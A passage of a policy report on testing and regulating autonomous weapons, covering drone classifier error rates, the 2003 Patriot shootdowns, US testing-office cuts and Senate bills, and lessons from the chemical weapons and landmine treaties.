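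The arithmetic also assumes that the flights are independent and resemble those in the war. Three thousand flights over one field in June are weak evidence of how the system will perform over a village in January. The testers also have to define a failure. The Pentagon's term is "unintended engagement", which covers force against anyone or anything the operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Hitting a tractor by mistake plainly counts. To decide whether destroying a tank beside an occupied house counts, the testers have to judge proportionality themselves, because the software could not.

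Even a good result leaves some risk. An army that launched 20,000 drones with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 should expect about 20 wrong attacks.

### A 98% accurate drone on a farm road

A low error rate can still produce many wrong targets if military vehicles are rare. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through the search area and 20 of them are military. A classifier that flags 95% of the military vehicles and 2% of the 980 civilian ones would flag 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. Slightly more than half of the vehicles the weapon would attack are civilian.

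The manufacturer could truthfully advertise this classifier as 98% accurate, because it sorts about 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. Results also vary with the setting, even though the software is the same:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (an armored battle) | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
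| 20 (a farm road near the front) | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 2 (a road far behind it) | 2 | 20 | 91% |

Engineers can improve the third row by raising the classifier score required for the drone to attack. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 80% of military vehicles but flags just 0.2% of civilian ones, which comes to 16 military vehicles and about 2 civilian ones. The army would miss four military vehicles instead of one, but would spare about 18 more civilian vehicles. Engineers set this trade-off with a single number in the software, but whether it is a good one is a legal and moral question.

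The drone could also take a second look before attacking. If its mistakes were independent, two looks would cut the false flags from 2% to 0.04%, or fewer than one of the 980 civilian vehicles. But a tractor that resembles a tank from one angle will probably resemble one on the next pass too. A different sensor, such as a heat camera, helps more, and so does an operator with time to look.

These figures make the ICRC's proposal to keep the weapons away from civilians look less blunt than its critics suggest. If no civilian vehicles are in the area, even a mediocre classifier harms none. Limiting where soldiers use the drone can therefore protect civilians as well as years of work on its software. Reviewers cannot approve a drone on its error rate alone, because they also need an estimate of how many civilian vehicles it will meet. The commander needs a new estimate on the day of use.

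### Why test results lapse

A drone's original trials measure how it performs before the enemy has reacted to it. An enemy who loses tanks to the drone will study how it finds them. Crews can cover a tank with a metal cage, park it in a barn, or leave out inflatable decoys to waste drones. The enemy can also move troops in civilian vans, which is much worse for civilians, because once the attacking army adds vans to its target list, any van in the area could be hit.

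The setting can change without any enemy action. At harvest time, for example, the number of tractors on the road may rise tenfold. The classifier might then be as accurate as before, but a larger share of its targets would be civilian.

Retraining is the most awkward cause because it is also the remedy for the others. When engineers teach the network to recognize tanks under cages, they adjust many of its internal values at once, so its behavior can also change on unrelated vehicles. It may catch more tanks but start to flag combine harvesters. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 successful flights were evidence about the old version. If the supplier sends an update every two weeks, the army would need more than 200 trial flights a day to repeat the full test for each update.

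Engineers can reduce this work by automatically running recorded flights through the new version and comparing its choices with the old version's. This catches many new mistakes with little effort, but the recordings cover only past enemy behavior and weather, so some fresh trials remain necessary. How many is a matter of judgment, and suppliers, soldiers and lawyers have different interests in the decision.

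### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of a tested weapon with autonomous functions are those of the Patriot air defense system in the Iraq war. On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defense. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed an American Navy pilot, Nathan White, after the system misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

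The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the Tornado in 2004. It found that the criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered such missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's crew had trained mainly on generic threats and had not learned to spot false alarms. Their main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its own equipment had failed. The inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

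Several of these faults correspond to lines in the drone's specification. The classifier's criteria were too loose, the battery had no safe default for a unit that had lost contact, and the supervisors could stop the attack but had no good reason to distrust what the screen showed. The last fault shows that a human supervisor is not always a sufficient safeguard.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles. It also found that the system was heavily automated, that its operators learned to trust the software, and that they needed more control over it. The panel noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot units. That gave batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.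 By the shortcut above, showing an error rate below one in a million would take three million trials without a mistake.

More testing might not have helped, because the failure was partly one of enforcement. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, wrote that operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked. He added that software upgrades did not fix the problem satisfactorily and that the crews' training did not include the warnings.

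The United States describes Patriot's decades of use as "without legal controversy". That may be accurate about the law, since nobody argued that Patriot was an unlawful weapon, but it is a poor guide to how safely the weapon worked.

### Figures from recent wars

Armies have released little comparable evidence about newer weapons. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that software steering Ukrainian drones over the last stretch of their flight raised their success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. In those attacks an operator usually picks the target, and the software mainly overcomes jamming. The success rate measures how often drones hit what they were aimed at, not how often software that chooses its own targets would choose a civilian one.

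An accuracy figure from Israel's war in Gaza is closer to that question, though it concerns a different kind of system. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the army had used software called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. The army reportedly approved wide use after a manual check of several hundred names found the software right about 90% of the time. Officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each name before a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

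If the reported figure is right, about one in ten people flagged was not a militant, even by the army's own check. Commanders need to know this rate, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, but its value depends on how broadly the army defined a militant and whom it sampled. No army is known to have published such a rate for an autonomous weapon in combat, so claims that these weapons do or don't spare civilians remain largely untested in public.

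### The Pentagon's independent testers

A regulator outside the manufacturer must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but weapons have no such regulator. The nearest equivalent in the United States is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 because it distrusted the military services' reports on their own weapons. The office is part of the Pentagon, but its director also reports to Congress and does not work for the officials who buy the weapons.

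In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous number. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two thirds, according to Liang. The Pentagon has also stopped publishing its reports on weapons testing, as Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money, while critics warn of costly mistakes.

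*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Congress's auditors found staff cuts had already let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. The lack of documentation is worrying because a commander can work around a known weakness, for example by keeping a drone away from farmland, but not one that nobody recorded.

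Defenders of the cuts can point out that the individual services still run their own trials, and that soldiers can die if slow testing keeps a weapon they need from reaching them. This is a reasonable argument for faster testing, but a weaker one for a smaller independent check, because the services running those trials also want the weapons. The cuts also weaken the American case abroad. The United States is asking other governments to accept national testing instead of a treaty, so it has good reason to keep its own testers strong and their findings public.

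### The Senate's attempt to write standards into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defense authorization bill on June 10, 2026. The vote was 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the bill's provisions on AI and autonomous weapons as the committee's first attempt to regulate this field.

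Parts of the committee's text resemble an engineering specification. According to Liang, it would require a means of stopping a system, fail-safe mechanisms and targeting records, as well as systems that human operators can supervise and that give the people in charge adequate monitoring data.

The Pentagon would also have to set up a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are the most useful entries because fatal errors are rare. A single unit may never see a fatal error, but dozens of units may each notice the software briefly misidentifying a friendly aircraft as a missile. If Patriot crews had pooled such reports before 2003, the pattern might have been harder to ignore.

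Most of the text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that shows in more detail how they meant the standards to work. The bill would make the independent testing office responsible for ensuring that each covered system works in realistic conditions, whichever purchasing route the Pentagon uses. It would also keep Directive 3000.09's rules on reprogramming and on retesting changed software, require testers to look for unanticipated behavior, and include prototypes in routine testing.

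Some of the bill's other provisions are weaker than they appear. It sorts "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels according to how dangerous a failure would be, but it does not specify what the operator must do, which is what made the phrase unclear. An approval would last three years, during which a supplier that updates every two weeks would release 78 versions. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would also count as approved. The testing office could order new trials after a change, but only if it had enough staff to detect the change.

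The bill would also exempt supervised weapons that fire at objects to stop sudden or massed attacks. Patriot, the system with the best-documented failure, fits that description, so the bill's duties for autonomous weapons would not apply to it, though older laws on testing still would. The bill would also let an under secretary temporarily waive the updated legal review before fielding, in response to a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The waiver in the Pentagon's existing directive is narrower.

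Another Democrat, Adam Schiff, proposed wider coverage in the *HALO Act* (2026), which would also apply design and safety requirements to semi-autonomous weapons, including those that use AI only to recommend targets. It would cover a drone whose operator approves each strike within two seconds. The committee instead combined the Coons-Reed text with large parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

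One expert, Tsotniashvili, told the Small Wars Journal that turning the directive into law was necessary but insufficient, and that the rules needed more detail for human oversight to be "meaningful rather than ceremonial". The committee's list of features has this weakness, because a manufacturer can fit a stop button, a display and a recorder, and the operator may still have no time to press the button or no reason to doubt the display.

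The provisions had apparently not become law by early December 2026. The Senate did not debate the bill in July because a motion to take it up received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. In September the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, expected the two chambers to start negotiating a joint text, perhaps with only a committee draft from the Senate (POGO, 2026). In late October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong rules (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists House documents but no joint text.

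Congress decides the testing office's funding in a separate spending bill, and the Senate's version was still a committee draft in mid-November, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). If Congress approved both the autonomy provisions and the requested cut, the office would have to test every covered autonomous weapon, and retest those that changed, with a third of its former budget.

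## Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

Only American officials and lawmakers oversee the Pentagon's testing office. For chemical weapons, states agreed to far more intrusive oversight by an international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors may enter arsenals and private factories. The treaty that created the OPCW bans the weapons completely and also sets technical rules for thousands of companies that have never made one.

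### The 1925 ban on use

Germany released chlorine gas on the Western Front in 1915, and the two sides used 17 toxic agents before the First World War ended. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes how horror at these attacks led to the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left governments free to develop, produce and stockpile them.

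The Protocol had no inspectors. Some countries, including the United States, also joined on the condition that the ban would lapse if an enemy used chemical weapons first, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. These reservations reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first and gave each government a reason to keep a stockpile.

Germany and the Allies held thousands of tons of chemical agents in the Second World War but did not use them against each other in battle. Fear of retaliation probably explains this better than the Protocol does. Italy gassed Ethiopian troops in the 1930s, and Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s, when neither attacker expected retaliation in kind.

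### A ban that depends on purpose

Negotiations on a wider ban began in Geneva in the early 1970s. About 40 countries took part directly, and in the later years they worked from a draft that they, too, called the rolling text. They finished in September 1992. Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. Its parties may not develop, produce, possess, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have.

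The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended use, a rule called the general purpose criterion. Under the treaty text on the legal database PacLII, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and policing. A list of banned chemicals would not have worked on its own, because factories use phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, to make plastics, and a chemist can always invent a poison that no list includes.

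The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors test a claim about intentions. Suppose a company makes 40 tons a year of thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas, and sells 10 of them to ink makers. The company has a lawful use for the chemical, but it still has to explain the other 30 tons.

The criterion also covers poisons that are not on the treaty's lists, such as epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that epibatidine had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, explained in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that anyone who uses a toxic chemical to kill or harm people is using a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory.

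### Schedules, declarations and inspections

Inspectors cannot examine the purpose of every chemical in every factory, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that determine which companies must report and how closely inspectors watch them. Joe Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, explained the thresholds at a hearing in April 1997, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records:

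| Group | Example | Who reports | American sites Biden expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct ingredients, little or no commercial use | Sarin | Producers and users | 11 |
| Schedule 2: direct ingredients, limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients, wide commercial use | Phosgene | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 |
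| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 companies |

These thresholds are effectively engineering standards, because they are precise, governments can adjust them, and a company that files its figures may keep making the chemical. But the thresholds do not define what the treaty bans. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, but a commander who drops a cylinder of it on a village still breaks the treaty.

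Companies send their figures to a national office, which passes them to the OPCW, and inspectors then visit a selection of the declared sites. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) puts the number of industry inspections planned for 2025 at 200, with sampling and analysis on only six. The organisation intends to return to its target of 241 in 2027. The Office of Technology Assessment expected inspectors to need access to any of tens of thousands of plants. Even if there were only 20,000, inspecting them all at 200 a year would take a century, so the system relies on choosing the riskier sites and on companies not knowing which year they will be inspected.

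The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory at short notice. The accused government cannot refuse, but it can negotiate over which rooms and records the inspectors see, which diplomats call managed access. No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The requesting government might reveal how it knew about the site, and finding nothing would strengthen the accused government's position. It is hard to tell whether the possibility of an inspection deters anyone.

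### Destroying the stockpiles

OPCW inspectors also watched governments destroy their weapons. Figures from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, add up to 72,304 metric tons of declared chemical weapons. The OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction sites. Fourteen countries declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

The United States destroyed the last declared weapons in July 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect. The treaty had allowed ten years, with a possible extension of five, but safe destruction was harder and more expensive than governments had expected. Other parties tolerated the delay, probably because inspectors could confirm that the stocks were shrinking.

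Some weapons remain outside that total. By October 2025 teams in China had recovered 170,762 chemical weapon items that Japan had abandoned there, and the OPCW had verified the destruction of 133,659 of them. Four countries (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan) have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Why agreement came in 1992

By the late 1980s, chemical weapons had little military value for the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned most of them. A modern army can protect its soldiers with masks and suits, the wind can blow gas back, and contaminated ground slows the attacker too. Explosives could destroy the same targets more reliably. The superpowers did not need chemical weapons to attack unprotected people, although the weapons still worked for that purpose, as when Iraq gassed Kurdish civilians in 1988.

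The stigma was also real, but it had existed since the First World War without stopping anyone from stockpiling. Stigma and low military value were both old by 1992, so neither explains why governments agreed then and not in 1972. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the talks moved slowly for two decades until the Cold War waned, Iraq's use of gas against Iran made a ban more urgent, and Saddam Hussein's threats in the 1991 Gulf War showed Americans that their troops were at risk. That May, President George H. W. Bush promised to give up chemical retaliation once a treaty took effect, dropping the exception that had greatly weakened the 1925 ban.

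In 1992 the United States and Russia, which had the two largest chemical arsenals, wanted to get rid of weapons they did not expect to use. The Pentagon, by contrast, now wants many more autonomous weapons, and the two countries cooperate far less than they did then.

### How chemical companies shaped the inspections

Chemical manufacturers had to open their plants to the inspectors, and they worried most about their trade secrets. The inspection teams would include people from rival countries, who might be tempted to collect more information than they needed. The large American companies decided to help write the rules. Their trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, held seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Australia also ran a trial at a plant and reported the results to the Conference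 on Disarmament, the negotiating forum, in February 1992.

In trials like these, engineers can learn what an inspector needs to see and what a company can safely cover. The treaty gives companies notice of inspections and limits how long they last. Governments may also negotiate a facility agreement, which sets the terms and scope of inspections at a particular plant in advance. Managers can shroud sensitive equipment. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that companies could manage the risk of espionage with good preparation, and that spies already had many other ways to steal secrets.

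Industry representatives also helped design the paperwork. Biden told the hearing that 90% of the roughly 2,000 American companies the treaty covered would have to file only one brief form. Oil refineries, explosives makers and polymer producers were exempt.

The companies also stood to gain from the treaty. It restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out, and the association's president, Fred Webber, warned a senator in a letter that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if the United States did not join. The Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC* quotes the letter.

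Opponents argued that the association spoke only for big business. Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, said it represented 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who thought large companies cope easily with regulators and that the burden keeps smaller rivals out. This is a fair warning about any rules that market leaders help to write. The treaty's thresholds partly address this concern, since few small firms make 200 tons of any chemical. The association's members also accounted for more than 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, so they would host many of the inspections. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26, according to Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban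 in force*.

The chemical industry's role in the ban is the nearest precedent for AI companies that want to help write the rules for their own industry. But the chemical companies were not selling chemical weapons, so the ban brought them paperwork and inspections without taking away a profitable product. Anduril and Helsing do sell weapons with autonomous functions. The chemical industry's example suggests that companies can help make inspections workable, but it is weak evidence of whether they would support a ban on something they sell.

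### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The OPCW verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). In January 2026 OPCW investigators published their fifth report on who was responsible for attacks in Syria. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

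The inspectors had known for years that Syria's declaration was false. Since 2014 they had reported 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of possible warfare agents, and by March 2026 they had settled only seven. Assad's fall in December 2024 gave them much better access. In May 2026 they found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Cooperation with the new authorities has had problems, though. In January they told the inspectors that 75 suspicious cylinders, which the OPCW had advised them to safeguard, had gone to a scrapyard.

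The inspectors detected Syria's cheating, but that did not stop it. The treaty's parties suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, more than seven years after it joined. The United States bombed Syrian targets outside the treaty in 2017 and 2018 after chemical attacks. Assad could reasonably have judged penalties like these bearable. The cleanup now depends largely on voluntary contributions, and Koblentz reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

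### Poisons that were not on the list

In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists developed. Dawn Sturgess, a British woman, died that July after coming into contact with the same agent. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name a culprit. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

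No schedule listed Novichoks at the time. The parties added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, their first change to the schedules. Less than a year later, OPCW laboratories found traces of a similar agent in samples from Navalny, who had survived a poisoning. Even the longer list did not cover that agent. In 2021, 55 member states issued a joint statement about the case, according to The Trench's *OPCW*.

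A technical list will always lag behind people trying to get around it. Because the treaty bans chemicals based on their intended purpose, both poisonings were illegal from the start, and the parties could argue about who was responsible instead of whether the chemical was covered.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

Police may use the tear gas CS against rioters, but the treaty forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW reported three times between November 2024 and June 2025 that two laboratories, working separately, had found CS in samples from the Ukrainian front line. It did not say who had used the gas, because Ukraine had asked only for help in identifying it. According to The Moscow Times (2024), Britain and the United States accuse Russia of also using chloropicrin, an older and more dangerous agent. Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine, most recently over two alleged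 attacks in 2026 that Aleshin (2026) describes for the Russian state outlet Vesti.

The OPCW has a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria. Elsewhere it can lend experts to a national investigation, and Ukraine completed one with its help in November 2026. In the 79-page report, Ukraine blames Russian troops for a tear gas attack in 2024. The OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence up to its standards, and 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the result, according to *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026). Russia's envoy claimed that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases, according to Ukrainian National News (2026).

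Tear gas shows a weakness in a ban based on purpose. Governments do not have to accept regular inspections of their riot control agents, so the OPCW cannot verify that police stocks are used only for policing, as Arias acknowledged. The OPCW also cannot open a case on its own initiative. When several African governments raised allegations against Sudan in 2025, the matter stayed with the member states.

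### How far the comparison reaches

Opponents of the chemical treaty made some of the same arguments that governments now make against a treaty on autonomous weapons. Helms told the 1997 hearing that the treaty would "do nothing to reduce the danger of chemical weapons". He was wrong about the large arsenals, though partly right about rulers like Assad. States banned chemical weapons even though they were harder to police than nuclear weapons, which need a large and specialized industry. Imperfect verification is therefore a weak reason to reject every ban, although an unenforced ban will mostly restrain governments that have little wish to break it.

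Much of the daily work of verifying the ban also relies on technical standards. Besides the thresholds and the facility agreements, the OPCW has rules for tracking samples from the battlefield to the laboratory, and it tests the laboratories. In a recent trial on natural toxins, 23 of 28 laboratories got the maximum score. A laboratory can show that CS was used in a trench, but that use is a violation only because of the prohibition.

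Chemical weapons inspectors have two advantages that software inspectors would lack. Chemicals leave traces, and a sample from a Syrian site visited in August 2025 contained both a warfare agent and the products of its decay. Quantities are also evidence of intent, because a factory that makes 30 tons more of a chemical than it can sell raises suspicion. An army can copy targeting software onto 10,000 drones at almost no cost, so the number of copies is not evidence of their purpose.

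The general purpose criterion could still be a useful model for a rule on autonomous weapons, since it allows a technology but forbids a use of it. Negotiators would need other evidence of intent, such as the type of warhead or the target list, instead of the quantities and traces of chemicals.

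## Landmines and cluster munitions: standards and bans on the same weapons

Landmines allow a comparison between a ban and design rules for the same weapon. The chemical treaty does not, because nobody ever proposed design standards for nerve gas. In May 1996 the parties to the CCW agreed on technical standards for anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them or touching a wire. Nineteen months later, 122 states signed a treaty that bans those mines whatever their design. Both agreements are still in force.

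Mines also share a feature with autonomous weapons. The soldier who lays one does not know who will set it off, or when.

### What the 1996 standards require

The standards are in the technical annex of the CCW's Amended Protocol II. According to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*, the annex covers detectability, self-destruction, self-deactivation and the recording of minefields. Many modern mines were almost entirely plastic, and metal detectors missed them, so the protocol forbids armies to use anti-personnel mines that give a detector a weaker signal than eight grams of iron in one lump.

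The other two design rules apply mainly to mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, because nobody can map or fence those accurately. At least 90% of the mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that makes it harmless, typically a battery that powers the fuse and runs down. With both mechanisms, at most 1 mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

Suppose artillery scatters 10,000 mines that just meet the standard:

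| Time after laying | Mines that may still work | Unexploded mines on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Day 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 120 | 10 | 1,000 |

Engineers can reach a rate of 1 in 1,000 with two fairly ordinary mechanisms. If 10% of the mines fail to explode on time, the batteries need to run down in 99 of every 100 of those. By the same shortcut as for drone trials, testing the mechanisms separately takes about 30 and 300 trials without a failure, while testing them together takes about 3,000. Separate tests are enough only if the two failures are independent, and severe cold, for example, might slow both the timer and the battery.

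The standard removes most of the danger, measured in mine-days (one working mine in the ground for one day). Over ten years, 10,000 ordinary mines that nobody clears or sets off add up to 36.5 million mine-days. The same number of mines that just meet the standard add up to about 425,000, a little over 1% as many, and about 300,000 of those fall in the first month.

During that first month, a family fleeing the fighting may cross the field while every mine works. Afterward, a deminer cannot tell the 10 live mines from the 990 dead ones and has to treat them all as live. The area to search also stays the same when fewer mines are live. In 2025 clearance teams cleared 163 square kilometers and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines, or roughly 1,400 square meters per mine, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the British demining charity Mines Advisory Group.

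The protocol also leaves a large gap, because mines laid by hand need not self-destruct if the army marks, fences and guards the minefield and clears it before leaving. These duties lapse if an enemy attack drives the army off the ground, even though the minefield then loses its fences and guards. States could also postpone the rules on detection and self-destruction for up to nine years for mines they already owned. Belarus made a declaration under the self-destruction clause, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

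### The American case for "smart" mines

The United States went well beyond the protocol's requirements. Its scatterable mines destroy themselves after a set time between four hours and 15 days, and their batteries run out within about three months. American officials argued that the humanitarian harm came from mines that stay live for decades, so governments should ban those and keep the short-lived kind. Commanders wanted short-lived mines to protect an exposed flank quickly and to stop enemy soldiers from removing anti-tank mines by hand.

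In 2020 a Pentagon official put the chance that an American mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in 1 million. At that rate, a batch of 10,000 mines would almost certainly have none still active. Proving the rate by testing whole mines would take about 500,000 trials without a failure, so the figure presumably comes from multiplying the failure rates of the separate mechanisms.

Self-destructing mines failed far more often in the 1991 Gulf War than supporters of smart mines had claimed. American forces scattered about 118,000 of them. Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the military's claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have left about 12 unexploded, but a contractor clearing one part of Kuwait had found well over a thousand. Most had probably lost battery power by then, and the failure rate may still have been within the protocol's generous 10% limit.

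Opponents of the mines also raised fairness, arguing that if rich countries kept expensive mines as an exception, poorer countries would see little reason to give up cheap ones. In 2024 a Ukrainian seller offered a simple blast mine on social media for about $2.50 each on orders of a thousand. An electronic timer, a battery and the trials to prove they work cost far more.

### The ban that followed in 1997

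Campaigners wanted a complete prohibition in 1996, but the CCW's consensus rule made that impossible. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa and invited them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Only governments that already favored a ban had much reason to come.

The United States joined the talks late. It asked for exceptions for Korea, where mines lie along the border with the North, and for the smart anti-personnel mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The other negotiators refused both, and in September 1997 President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign.

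The Ottawa treaty forbids its parties to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They must destroy their stocks within four years, though they may keep a few mines for training. They must also clear mined land within ten years, but can ask for more time. The treaty allows no reservations.

The ban depends on how a mine is set off. A Russian mine called the MOB can explode when a soldier sends a signal or when someone disturbs a tripwire. The treaty permits the mine with the signal and forbids it with the tripwire, although the casing and explosive are the same. Similarly, the two drones differ only in whether an operator must approve the strike. But a tripwire is easier to find than a software setting, and deminers and journalists photograph mines in the ground.

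The treaty has no standing inspectors like the OPCW's. Governments file yearly reports, and campaigners check them. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying Soviet-designed PMN-2 mines on their border and used the treaty's procedure to demand an explanation through the UN Secretary-General. Cambodia denied it and said the mines were old. A British mine expert who looked at photographs told Reuters that the mines appeared to have been in the ground for a few months at most. The physical evidence could date the mines fairly well but has not settled who laid them.

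### Stockpiles, factories and casualties

ICBL-CMC, the campaign behind the ban, tracks its effects in a yearly report. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) gives the most detail on production and use, and the 2026 edition, published on November 24, updates the casualty and membership figures. ICBL-CMC combines the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, so its judgments are partisan, but governments and the UN use its counts.

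| | Amended Protocol II (1996) | Ottawa treaty (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| States bound | Just over 100 | 162 |
| Stockpiles | No general duty to destroy them | 94 states have finished, destroying more than 55 million mines |
| Production | Legal for mines that meet the rules | Forbidden |
| Trade | Illegal for mines the protocol bans, and to armed groups | Forbidden, except for destruction or training |
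| Cleared land | Whoever controls the territory must clear it, without a fixed deadline | 32 states have cleared every known minefield |

More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor 2025 lists 12 producers, all outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and only four of them as active: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. India, Russia and South Korea are parties to Amended Protocol II, so production has continued under its standards, as the drafters intended. Legal trade between governments had almost stopped by the late 1990s.

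Recorded casualties fell from about 25 people killed or injured a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, according to earlier editions of the Landmine Monitor, and then rose again. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, or 19 a day, some 84% of them civilians. That total was 10% higher than in 2024, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured.

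These counts include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs as well as mines, and they omit unreported victims. If reporting improved over the years, the early decline was larger than the counts show.

### How much the ban can take credit for

The treaty's clearest result is the destruction of stockpiled mines. Armies would eventually have scrapped some of the older ones anyway, but the treaty set a deadline, and states with defensive uses for mines met it. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million.

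Casualties fell partly because long wars ended in heavily mined countries, including Angola in 2002 and Sri Lanka in 2009, and partly because donors paid for clearance and for teaching people to avoid mines. The treaty helped with both efforts by setting clearance deadlines and giving affected countries a right to seek help. Nobody can say how much of the money donors would have given without the treaty.

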